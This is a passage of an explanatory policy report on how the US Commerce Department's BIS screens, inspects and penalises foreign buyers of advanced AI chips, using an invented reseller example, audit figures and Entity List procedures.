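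The physical tests are more useful. A data centre should be able to confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space for the servers it is buying. BIS advises sellers to get this confirmation in writing and, ideally, to visit or send an independent auditor. It recommends extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more, which could give Chinese companies access to large numbers of chips. Cedar's 100 servers, at roughly 10 kilowatts each, would need about one megawatt before cooling, so a smuggler of Cedar's size would be well below the 10-megawatt threshold.

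A seller should also check when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. The seller should tell the customer that US rules apply to the chips and get a signed certificate naming the end user, the intended use and the installation address. A customer that rents out computing power should state whether it will let Chinese companies train AI models on the chips.

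Some of the alleged smugglers would have failed simple versions of these tests. Prosecutors say that ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips the company exported. In another case, they charged four people with buying chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, and with inventing contracts for users in Malaysia and Thailand.

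The guidance is advice, so a seller that skips a step hasn't necessarily broken a rule. However, ignoring a warning sign can count as evidence of knowledge.

### Relying on companies that profit from the sale

A seller that investigates its customer properly may lose the order. If it doesn't investigate properly, the revenue is certain, and it risks penalties only if somebody discovers that the chips were diverted.

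After the Super Micro charges in March 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that BIS could no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. They asked Lutnick to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until BIS had verified the end users in person. They also wanted Commerce to determine whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials about diversion.

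The senators were referring to May 2025 remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons, and that its customers monitor themselves carefully because they want to keep buying. The senators replied that Singapore was already investigating suspected diversion at the time. Weight is also a poor safeguard against smugglers who use ordinary freight companies, as the defendants in these cases allegedly did.

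The senators also argued that if Nvidia couldn't detect diversion in Southeast Asia, it could hardly monitor customers in China. Their worry about Nvidia's ability to track its chips is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Nvidia knew about the smuggling. Prosecutors charged people connected with Super Micro, which buys Nvidia's chips and builds them into servers, so Nvidia was one step further from the final customer. When reporters questioned its licensed sales to China in November, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo answered that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". His answer was about what the Chinese military wants and didn't explain how Nvidia checks its customers.

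### Using licence conditions to monitor buyers

A licence lets BIS demand information that it would otherwise have to discover for itself. The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China is the most detailed example. Besides the supply limits, user screening and laboratory tests already described, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to:

- list the customers who will use the chips remotely, if they are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent company there;
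- describe the physical security at the buyer's site;
- confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no barred party will get remote access;
- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that it won't pass the trained parameters of an AI model to anyone the application doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

If any of this is false, BIS can investigate that specific statement without having to prove a smuggling route. Under the rule, BIS will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts "using any methods it deems appropriate".

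The laboratory test also affects tracking because it must take place in the United States. The chips are made in Taiwan, but every H200 sold under this policy has to pass through an American port, which requires an export filing. The test measures only performance and can't identify who will use the chips.

Most of these requirements apply before the chips are exported. The rule doesn't require regular reports on where the chips are after delivery or an updated list of remote users, though BIS can add such conditions to individual licences. BIS therefore relies heavily on the original review for what it knows about the buyer.

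New York Times reporting has raised doubts about those reviews. BIS approved a 17-month-old company called New Matrix to build H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT: U.S. Cleared Nvidia H200s for Chinese Firms* (2026). Reporters who visited the company's listed address in Beijing found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. According to corporate records, two of its main owners had connections to companies linked to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. New Matrix didn't respond to the newspaper. The Times had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra.

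BIS tells sellers to look into recent founding dates and doubtful addresses, though an empty registered office doesn't prove that a company is a front, since the company may work elsewhere. BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

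BIS can't tell from a licence, even a sound one, where the chips are on a given day. In August 2026 China allowed the first deliveries of H200s to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Times of AI.

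Chips in storage are hard to monitor because an inspector can count them but can't yet tell who will use them. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so moving chips from Hong Kong to the mainland isn't a reexport. The owner may not need further permission to move them if the end user and use stay the same and the licence doesn't specify a location.

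## What happens when officials inspect a foreign customer?

BIS usually has to make an end-use check to find out whether a foreign company still has the chips it bought. Officials make a pre-license check before shipment to see whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as declared.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to its annual report. It had averaged about 1,500 a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The total covers every kind of controlled item, and BIS doesn't say how many of the checks concerned AI chips.

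Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-license checks. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, when inspectors can discover that chips are missing but can't recover them. BIS made roughly one pre-license check for every 560 license applications it handled. Visiting a buyer before approval is the most direct way to notice an empty office like the one reporters found at New Matrix's address in Beijing. The November 2026 rule should bring in more applications for sales to Southeast Asia, which would give BIS more chances to visit buyers before approving sales, if it has enough staff.

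### Arranging the visit

In the invented example, a specialist in Washington decides to check the 100 servers that Birch sent to Cedar in Malaysia. The specialist opens a record in BIS's case management system and notifies the export control officer for the region, who works from the US embassy in Singapore. The software doesn't send a reminder if the specialist forgets to notify the officer.

Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,600. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks each, or more than two a week.

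Each officer covers the countries around their post, but some countries fall outside every officer's area. BIS sends these countries a "Sentinel team" of two agents, who usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024). At five or six checks per working day, the agents have little time to study a customer's accounts. BIS told the subcommittee that it could visit such a country only once every two or three years.

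BIS made few checks even where it had reason for suspicion. Press reports had identified Armenia as a route for American chips to Russia, and four large US chipmakers exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined.

The officer also needs the host country's cooperation. ECRA authorises BIS to verify shipments abroad, but an American statute can't give anyone the right to enter a warehouse in Johor or Shenzhen. Where the host government schedules the visits, BIS has to wait for its reply, and the customer may learn of the visit well in advance.

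Inspections are hardest in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites reports that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate there. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), former US official Nazak Nikakhtar said China's Ministry of Commerce routinely constrained the checks and sometimes gave American officials only half a day to complete one. BIS faces the same difficulty if it tries to inspect the H200s it has licensed for Chinese buyers.

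### The visit and the rating

At the site, the officer tries to find out whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods, and what it has done with them. Servers don't get used up the way chemicals and some other controlled goods do, so Cedar should be able to show the officer all 100 of them or provide documents that show where they went.

The officer can confirm that the machines in the room are the ones Birch shipped only if the file from Washington includes the exporter's list of serial numbers. Otherwise, the officer can confirm only that Cedar has some servers of the right kind. BIS's manual on conducting checks isn't much help with AI data centres either if the current edition is still the one that government auditors consulted, which dates from June 2011.

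The officer reports back to the specialist, who proposes one of three ratings for a supervisor to approve:

- **Favorable:** BIS found no violation. For example, the officer saw all of Cedar's servers running in its data centre.
- **Unfavorable:** BIS found signs of a violation, or the company gave false information. For example, Cedar's records show that it sent 60 of the servers to Dogwood, the Chinese company.
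- **Unverified:** The officer couldn't complete the check. Perhaps nobody at Cedar's address had heard of the company, or the government never arranged the visit.

BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that about 25 percent of checks end in an unfavorable or unverified rating. BIS tries to pick suspicious customers, and some of those rated unverified did nothing wrong, so this figure is not an estimate of the share of controlled exports that smugglers divert.

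The unverified rating is also different from the Unverified List. The rating is an internal record of one check, while the list is public, and BIS decides separately whether to put a company on it.

A favorable rating closes the matter. After either of the other two ratings, the specialist must add the company to the internal watch list, which helps BIS choose the license applications to research in depth. After an unfavorable rating, the specialist must also open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that special agents can develop into a case.

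If servers are missing from Kuala Lumpur, BIS agents may then visit Birch, the American exporter, at its office in Texas to find out what it knew about Cedar. If Birch was unaware of the diversion, the agents explain what happened and tell it to be more careful. One BIS official called this trying to "knowledge them up". The warning also makes it harder for Birch to plead ignorance if it sells to Cedar again.

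Officials use the watch list mainly to screen licence applications. Before November 2026, Birch didn't have to apply for a licence, so a warning about Cedar might not have reached anyone in time to stop the next shipment.

### When a government blocks a check

A host government can stall a check by not answering. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set deadlines in a memo titled "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use-Checks", listed among its *Enforcement Policy Memos*. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS adds the company to the Unverified List if the government hasn't allowed the check within 60 days of the request. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

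The first step is an inconvenience, much less serious than the second. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to sell to the company, and they need a signed statement from it before making sales that require no licence.

The second deadline doesn't guarantee that a company will go on the Entity List, however. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a committee adds companies by majority vote. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022), Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, also left some room for judgement, saying that companies would go on the list if the delay was "extreme enough".

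BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the day it announced the policy. They included the memory chip maker YMTC, several universities and a maker of carbon products. BIS removed nine others because it had verified them. For organisations already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately.

Under the policy, BIS can punish a company for its government's behaviour. A Chinese laboratory could answer every question from BIS and still lose its American suppliers because a ministry in Beijing didn't schedule a visit. To make this possible, BIS changed the Entity List criteria to cover organisations "at significant risk" of acting against US interests, as well as those that had already done so. It argued that goods it can't check may be diverted, whoever is responsible for the delay. The policy also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to ask their government to let the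 inspectors in.

There is some evidence that this worked. BIS later removed 27 more organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. BIS also approved 238 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the announcement, compared with 62 in fiscal 2022. But China lifted its pandemic restrictions during fiscal 2023, which would have made visits easier under any policy.

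### Who covers Southeast Asia?

Most of the alleged smuggling routes described so far run through Southeast Asia, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has one regional office. The BIS *ECO* page for Singapore lists eight countries in its area: Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. Four of them are among the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for high risk of diversion. Megaspeed, a data centre company that US officials visited in June 2025 and whose case Congress is now investigating, is also based in the area.

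BIS doesn't publish the number of officers in its Singapore office. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, based in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, India and Singapore. That fits BIS's older list of posts, which listed one officer in Singapore.

The office has probably grown since then. BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas in July 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Kessler asked Congress for money to raise that number to 65 but didn't break the 25 down by region, so the current number for Southeast Asia isn't public.

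Even several officers would struggle to keep up, because the office not only makes checks but also answers companies' questions about US export rules and works with governments across the region. Brazil, the fifth country in the November rule, is even further from BIS's usual posts. In 2024, none of the 11 export control officers was based in Latin America.

### The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong

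The most detailed evidence on how BIS handles checks in China is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026). The auditors reviewed all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for exports to China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024. They used BIS's case system to see whether each check had happened and whether staff had closed it on time and followed up on bad results. They also interviewed a specialist and several supervisors. The audit doesn't cover how BIS chose the shipments, and it isn't specifically about AI chips.

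| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1 in 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 1 in 14,600 |

The overall rate is about 0.007 percent, which the audit's summary describes only as "less than 1 percent." This rate is a poor measure of how often officials check AI chips, because the 9.3 million exports include goods of every kind, most of which BIS has no reason to inspect. The share of advanced chip shipments that officials checked would be more useful, but the audit doesn't give the total number of those shipments or the number checked.

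The table also leaves out servers that reach China through another country, the route that worries investigators most. A shipment to Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia, even if the buyer sends the servers to Shenzhen the next day, so a check on Cedar would not appear among the 642.

The auditors' main finding was that 99 verifications, about 15 percent of the total, were still open in the case system months or years after approval. Of these, 23 had never taken place. The goods involved were worth $1.75 million. The inspector general blacked out the descriptions of the goods at BIS's request, so outsiders can't tell whether they included chips. The sum is small for the chip trade. Grunewald and Fist describe a single smuggling order worth $120 million for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, and at that price $1.75 million would buy about 35 chips.

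When the auditors pointed out the 23 missing checks, BIS flagged the Chinese customers in its system so that they would face extra scrutiny before receiving more American goods. The audit doesn't mention BIS carrying out any of the missing checks later.

Staff had left the other 76 verifications open too long. BIS's guidance gives a specialist 10 days to submit a favorable result to a supervisor and 5 days to submit an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. In most of these cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist hadn't rated the result and sent it to a supervisor.

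As a result of some of the delays, specialists failed to put Chinese companies on the watch list after 13 checks with unfavorable or unverified results, and failed to open investigative leads after 5. BIS had reason to worry about these customers, but the licensing staff who might have used that information didn't get the usual warning. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had found the same failure in its May audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus. After the auditors raised the 13 cases, BIS added the companies to the watch list, opened leads, or did both.

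Managers learned of the 99 open cases only from the auditors. The case system can't send alerts about overdue checks, so supervisors have to open records one by one to find them. BIS told the auditors that it wouldn't add alerts, because it plans to replace its computer systems.

The inspector general recommended that BIS set up controls so that supervisors routinely follow each verification from approval to closure, and that the supervisors report open cases and unfinished follow-up to the head of enforcement. BIS agreed to both recommendations.

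BIS objected, however, to the conclusion that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong", saying the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General had examined only one part of its enforcement work. That is a fair criticism of the wording, since the audit didn't assess investigations, fines or arrests. The Inspector General's office answered that end-use checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers haven't diverted exported goods.

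BIS also blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses. Most of the 642 verifications took place under the Biden administration, but the period begins in October 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. The auditors were still working in February 2026, more than a year into his second.

### What a visit can prove

A visit shows what was in a building on one day. If an officer counts 100 servers at Cedar's data centre on a Tuesday, Cedar could still send them to China the following week, and BIS's file would continue to show a favorable rating. This is a bigger problem for chips than for heavy industrial equipment, because a server is valuable, fairly easy to transport and useful in any building with enough power and cooling.

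BIS's descriptions of a favorable rating differ. The June audit defines it as meaning that the customer is using the item "in full compliance" with its licence and the regulations. BIS officials told Senate staff it meant only that they had detected no violation, which is closer to what an officer can learn in an afternoon.

A dishonest customer may also prepare for the visit. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists fake compliance audits among the ways smugglers have obtained American chips. An officer who sees a tidy server room can't always tell whether it belongs to a working business or was staged for the visit, especially if the company knew the date in advance.

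A genuine data centre with every server in place may still be breaking the rules by renting too much computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. An officer visiting Cedar would find the right servers in the right building, owned by the right company, but nothing there would show that Dogwood was using them.

Bad results are therefore more informative than good ones. If 60 of Cedar's 100 servers are missing, Cedar has to explain where they went, and investigators can compare its answer with shipping and bank records. If all 100 are present, BIS has ruled out only the simplest form of diversion, and only up to that day. A second visit some months later would be a better test, but it would take time the officer could spend on a company nobody has visited.

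## What can Commerce do to a customer that diverts chips?

Suppose an officer visits Cedar, the Malaysian reseller in the invented example, and finds only 40 of its 100 servers. Because BIS can't send anyone to Shenzhen to collect the other 60, most of the measures that need no trial work through the customer's suppliers. BIS can restrict what American companies, and foreign companies that handle American goods, sell to Cedar from then on.

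The table lists these measures from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | Legal basis | What BIS needs | Speed | Public? | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | EAR part 766 | A belief that a violation may have occurred | After an inquiry | No | Reply to BIS |
| Letter alerting a seller | BIS guidance | Signs of diversion | On receipt | No | The seller can resolve the doubts itself |
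| "Is informed" letter | EAR § 744.11 and other sections | An unacceptable risk, or reasonable cause | On receipt | No | The seller can apply for a licence |
| Detention or seizure | ECRA and customs law | Suspicion to detain, probable cause to seize | At the port | Not routinely | Ask for the goods back or go to court |
| Unverified List | EAR § 744.15 | A check it couldn't complete | After 60 days, if a government blocks the check | Yes | Let BIS complete the check |
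| Refusing or revoking a licence | EAR part 750 | A security or foreign policy objection | Weeks or months to refuse, no notice to revoke | No | Appeal to the head of BIS |
| Temporary denial order | EAR § 766.24 | A likely violation | At once, without a hearing | Yes | Appeal to an administrative law judge |
| Entity List | EAR § 744.11 | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | No deadline for publication | Yes | Ask for removal |

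### Warning a company or its suppliers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends a warning letter when it believes a company may have broken the rules but doesn't think the case deserves a penalty. In fiscal 2025 it sent 455 of these letters and completed 53 formal administrative cases. A careless exporter may take the letter seriously because BIS can treat a second offence more harshly, but a company set up for smuggling has little reason to.

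BIS can also warn the companies that sell to a suspect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), which mainly concerns goods going to Russia, describes three ways of doing so:

- A "supplier list" letter names foreign companies that BIS considers a diversion risk. A seller can receive one even if it has never dealt with any of them.
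- A Project Guardian request asks a seller to look out for a particular customer, or for inquiries about a particular product. If an order arrives, BIS wants the seller to refuse it, or at least hold it, and contact the local enforcement office.
- A "red flag" letter tells a seller that an existing customer may have unlawfully passed on the same type of item before.

None of these letters forbids a sale. Suppose Birch, the Texas server builder, received a red flag letter about Cedar. Before shipping Cedar any more servers, Birch would need evidence that Cedar had stopped diverting them, and it should keep a record of why it found that evidence convincing. Without such evidence, it should drop the sale or apply for a licence. If Birch ignored the letter and BIS later brought a case against it, BIS would treat ignoring the letter as an aggravating factor. BIS gives credit to companies that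 cooperate with a Guardian request, even in a case about something else.

The letters reach only the companies BIS thinks to contact, so another server builder could sell to Cedar without knowing that BIS had doubts.

### "Is informed" letters

An "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement for the company that receives it. Under *§ 744.11 License requirements*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell Birch that it needs a licence to send certain items to Cedar. BIS can do this because of an unacceptable risk that Cedar is a front or shell company for somebody on the Entity List, or on the same grounds that would justify adding Cedar to the list.

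The main advantage of the notice is speed. A senior official can give it orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days, and BIS doesn't have to publish anything. A seller that ignores the notice faces the same penalties as for any other unlicensed export.

But the letter doesn't bind other sellers, and Cedar may never learn of it. To cut it off completely, BIS would have to write to every company that might supply Cedar, or name Cedar publicly.

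### Stopping shipments and licences

Seizure is the only measure in the table that takes chips away from a smuggler, and it generally works only before the chips leave the United States. ECRA lets BIS detain goods that it believes someone is about to export illegally. Customs law lets officers seize the goods if they have probable cause to believe this. The owner can ask for the goods back or contest the forfeiture in court.

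The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. These figures cover every kind of controlled item, and BIS doesn't say how many involved chips. A detention also isn't proof of smuggling, since officers may release a detained shipment after checking the paperwork.

The Unverified List is a poor fit for Cedar because BIS uses it for customers it couldn't check. The officer completed the check on Cedar and found that servers were missing.

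If Cedar's next order needs a licence, BIS can refuse the licence, but it must first tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply. It can suspend or revoke an existing licence without notice. The applicant can appeal either decision, but the under secretary who runs BIS, currently Jeffrey Kessler, rules on the appeal.

BIS can also withdraw "validated end-user" status, which lets approved foreign plants receive certain goods without individual licences. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, an interagency committee must vote unanimously to grant this status but can withdraw it by majority vote. Miller & Chevalier report that three Chinese facilities lost this status at the end of 2025.

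These powers are useful only if the customer depends on a licence or a special status. Before 19 November 2026 Birch needed no licence to ship to Cedar, so BIS had nothing to refuse or revoke.

### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order bars a company from taking part in exports subject to the EAR and forbids others to supply it with goods covered by those rules. BIS can obtain one against Cedar before proving a violation. Under the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS requests the order from the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement, who can issue it without first notifying Cedar or holding a hearing.

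BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation. Under the regulation, a violation is imminent if it is about to happen or if the circumstances make future violations likely, even if BIS doesn't know when they would occur. To show that they are likely, BIS can point to an earlier violation that was significant, deliberate or covert. Sixty missing servers and a false statement about who would use them would probably be enough.

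The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can request any number of renewals. Each renewal can last another 180 days, or a year if there is a pattern of repeated violations. Cedar can oppose a renewal in writing and demand a hearing, but the hearing would usually be limited to oral argument, without access to BIS's documents.

Cedar can also appeal to an administrative law judge at any time, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The judge only makes a recommendation, and the under secretary decides. In 2024, for example, BIS rejected an appeal by Alexey Sumchenko, whom it suspected of violations involving Russia. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Denies Temporary Denial Order Appeal Involving Alleged Russia Export Violations* (2024), the judge found that BIS "successfully demonstrated" the need for the order.

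An appeal can also fail because the order has already expired. PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* describes an appeal filed in February 2026, almost three years after the order it challenged had expired. The appellants wanted BIS to expunge the order and correct the public record. The judge took three months to recommend dismissal, though the regulation allows ten working days, and the under secretary dismissed the appeal as moot.

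It isn't clear how often BIS uses temporary orders against chip smugglers. In its annual report, BIS counted 29 denial orders in fiscal 2025, but it issued all of them after criminal convictions, when there is usually no longer an urgent need to stop a shipment.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

Once a company is on the Entity List, sellers anywhere in the world need a licence to supply it with the items its entry covers. The entry often covers everything subject to the EAR, so Cedar would lose lawful access to ordinary American software and spare parts as well as chips. Its entry would also state how BIS will review licence applications, usually with a presumption of denial.

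The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that Cedar has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the government can meet it without proving that Cedar diverted anything. When BIS listed the data centre company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, it cited a significant risk of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

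BIS can also list a company for obstructing an end-use check, for example by refusing the visit, lying to the officer, or delaying until the check is useless. BIS can't use this part of the regulations to list an American person, so it could list Cedar but not Birch.

The End-User Review Committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. Any of these departments can propose a company. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee needs a majority vote to add an entry and a unanimous vote to remove or change one.

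A listed company can ask the committee to remove it from the list, but a single department can block the request. The regulations allow no further appeal within Commerce, and ECRA exempts these decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies. A company's best chance is often to persuade the committee that it has changed. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese company and six aliases of another after both companies promised to improve their compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities*.

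### How a listing can stall

Under the voting rule, Commerce apparently can't block a listing by itself, but it has several opportunities to delay one because it chairs the committee and publishes the committee's decisions.

Suppose the Defense Department wants to list Cedar. It sends a proposal to the committee's chair, a Commerce official. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless everyone agrees to postpone. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets no deadline for the chair to circulate it.

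If the chair does circulate the proposal, and Defense, State and Energy vote for it while Commerce votes against, Commerce can take the dispute to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. Commerce also chairs the committee and the board, but it can't outvote the other departments there either.

If the majority wins every round, the decision counts as permission from all the departments to publish the change to the list. BIS still has to draft the change and has no deadline for doing so. Until the change takes effect, the decision does not restrict Cedar's suppliers.

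The procedure includes no step for the other departments to take if BIS never publishes a listing they voted for. They may escalate when they are dissatisfied with the outcome of a vote, but in this case they won. In practice they would have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce or the White House. A majority of departments can therefore favour a listing that never appears, and the public wouldn't necessarily know, because the list includes only decisions BIS has published.

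### Why the diverted chips keep running

A listing affects only Cedar's future purchases. The 60 servers in Shenzhen keep working, and Cedar still owns the 40 in Malaysia. To recover them, BIS would need help from the local authorities, who may have no reason to think Cedar broke local law.

The restrictions can still make the chips harder to use. Cedar can't lawfully get American replacement parts, and a technician who knowingly services diverted servers may be breaking US rules. But AI servers can run for years, and Dogwood, the company in Shenzhen, may find parts and technicians in China.

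How much a listing hurts a customer therefore depends on what it wants to buy in future. A cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year could lose its business, while a reseller that made its money from one large diversion may lose little because it has already been paid.

Cedar's owners can also start again under another name. Suppose they register a new company, Elm, at a new address, with a cousin as its director. Elm isn't on any list, so a seller that screens its name will find nothing.

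If BIS connects Elm to Cedar, it can send sellers an "is informed" letter about Elm, propose Elm for the Entity List, or, if many suspicious companies share Elm's address, propose the address. Listing an address affects every company that uses it, so registering another company there doesn't avoid the restrictions. But Elm can move, and BIS has to discover the connection first. Forming a company may take days, while adding one to the Entity List takes research, a vote and a published rule.

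The November 2026 licence requirement makes this trick harder in the five countries it covers, because Elm's supplier has to apply before shipping advanced chips there. In many other countries, Elm could still buy them without a licence application.

### The Affiliates Rule

A listed company can sometimes get chips through a subsidiary rather than a secret shell company. BIS had long applied the Entity List only to the companies and addresses it named, so a seller could often supply such a subsidiary without a licence.

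The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tried to change this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50 percent rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Miller & Chevalier). The Treasury Department already used a similar test for financial sanctions.

Under this rule, if Cedar owned 30 percent of Elm and another listed company owned 25 percent, their combined 55 percent would mean that sellers needed a licence to supply Elm. Sellers would have to find out who owned Elm, and BIS wouldn't have to discover the company, hold a vote or publish its name.

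The rule would not have stopped a careful smuggler. It would not have covered Elm if Cedar owned 49 percent and a cousin who wasn't on the list owned the other 51. An owner willing to forge an end-user certificate could also use false records to hide who owned the company, though the seller might then notice other warning signs.

For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule also overlapped with the headquarters rule, which already covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Affiliates Rule made the most difference for listed companies from other countries, such as Cedar, and for less advanced goods.

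It was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Miller & Chevalier attributes the suspension to trade negotiations between the United States and China.

Just before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) doesn't give a reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the US and China. At the same time, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China extended the suspension of its own restrictions on 16 American organisations by two months, in line with the latest trade talks.

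The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December 2026. It will automatically return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule. While the rule is suspended, BIS has to identify and list troublesome subsidiaries one by one.

### The pause in new listings

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely stopped adding companies to the Entity List soon after it introduced the Affiliates Rule. BIS claims 142 additions for 2025 in its annual report, and Miller & Chevalier count 143 in the published rules: 82 in March, 32 in September and 29 in October.

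The two totals may differ by one because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts. Its October rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), added 26 companies or other organisations and 3 addresses, so not all of the 143 were "entities". BIS also removed an entry in November. Both totals appear to leave out the Biden administration's January 2025 additions, which BIS mentions only in a footnote.

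Senator Elizabeth Warren said in a letter of 29 July 2026 that BIS had added nobody since the October rule appeared on 9 October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Miller & Chevalier likewise found no additions in the first half of 2026. One of Warren's questions refers to "four additions" in 2026, but this is probably a slip, because elsewhere in the letter she gives four as the number of Federal Register notices of all kinds that BIS had issued that year.

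According to Warren, BIS made 463 additions in 2022 and 465 in 2023, so even the 2025 total was less than a third of either. Many of the 2022 and 2023 additions followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which makes those years a high baseline. But a high baseline can't explain why BIS added nobody for more than nine months.

Warren's letter cites a June 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the United States had held off listing the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials considered security risks. The letter gives two accounts of who was responsible. One passage says BIS refused to add the companies, and another, based on reporting by Politico, says the Trump administration prevented BIS from adding them.

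A listing can stall at several points, so it matters which version is right. If the committee never voted, the departments may have disagreed or the chair may not have circulated the proposals. If a majority voted in favour, somebody must have escalated the decisions or held back their publication. Warren asked whether the committee was meeting regularly and whether BIS had refused to list the companies, and requested answers by 12 August.

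The administration's public documents don't explain the pause. The trade truce is a plausible reason, since listing many Chinese companies could have upset the negotiations, and the administration had already suspended the Affiliates Rule while they were under way. But the evidence for this is circumstantial. BIS published few rules of any kind in early 2026, so staff losses and slow decisions may also have contributed.

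BIS defends its overall record by saying that it has become stricter with companies already on the list. It says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to sell to listed companies, mostly the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The Biden total averages nearly 400 every nine months, so the fall is steep. Granting fewer licences makes existing listings more effective, but it doesn't affect companies that BIS hasn't listed.

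BIS showed that it is willing to use the list against suspected chip diversion when it listed Megaspeed and the six other companies in November 2026. But all seven are in Southeast Asia, so their listing doesn't show whether BIS is ready to resume listing companies in China.

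## When do violations lead to fines or prison?

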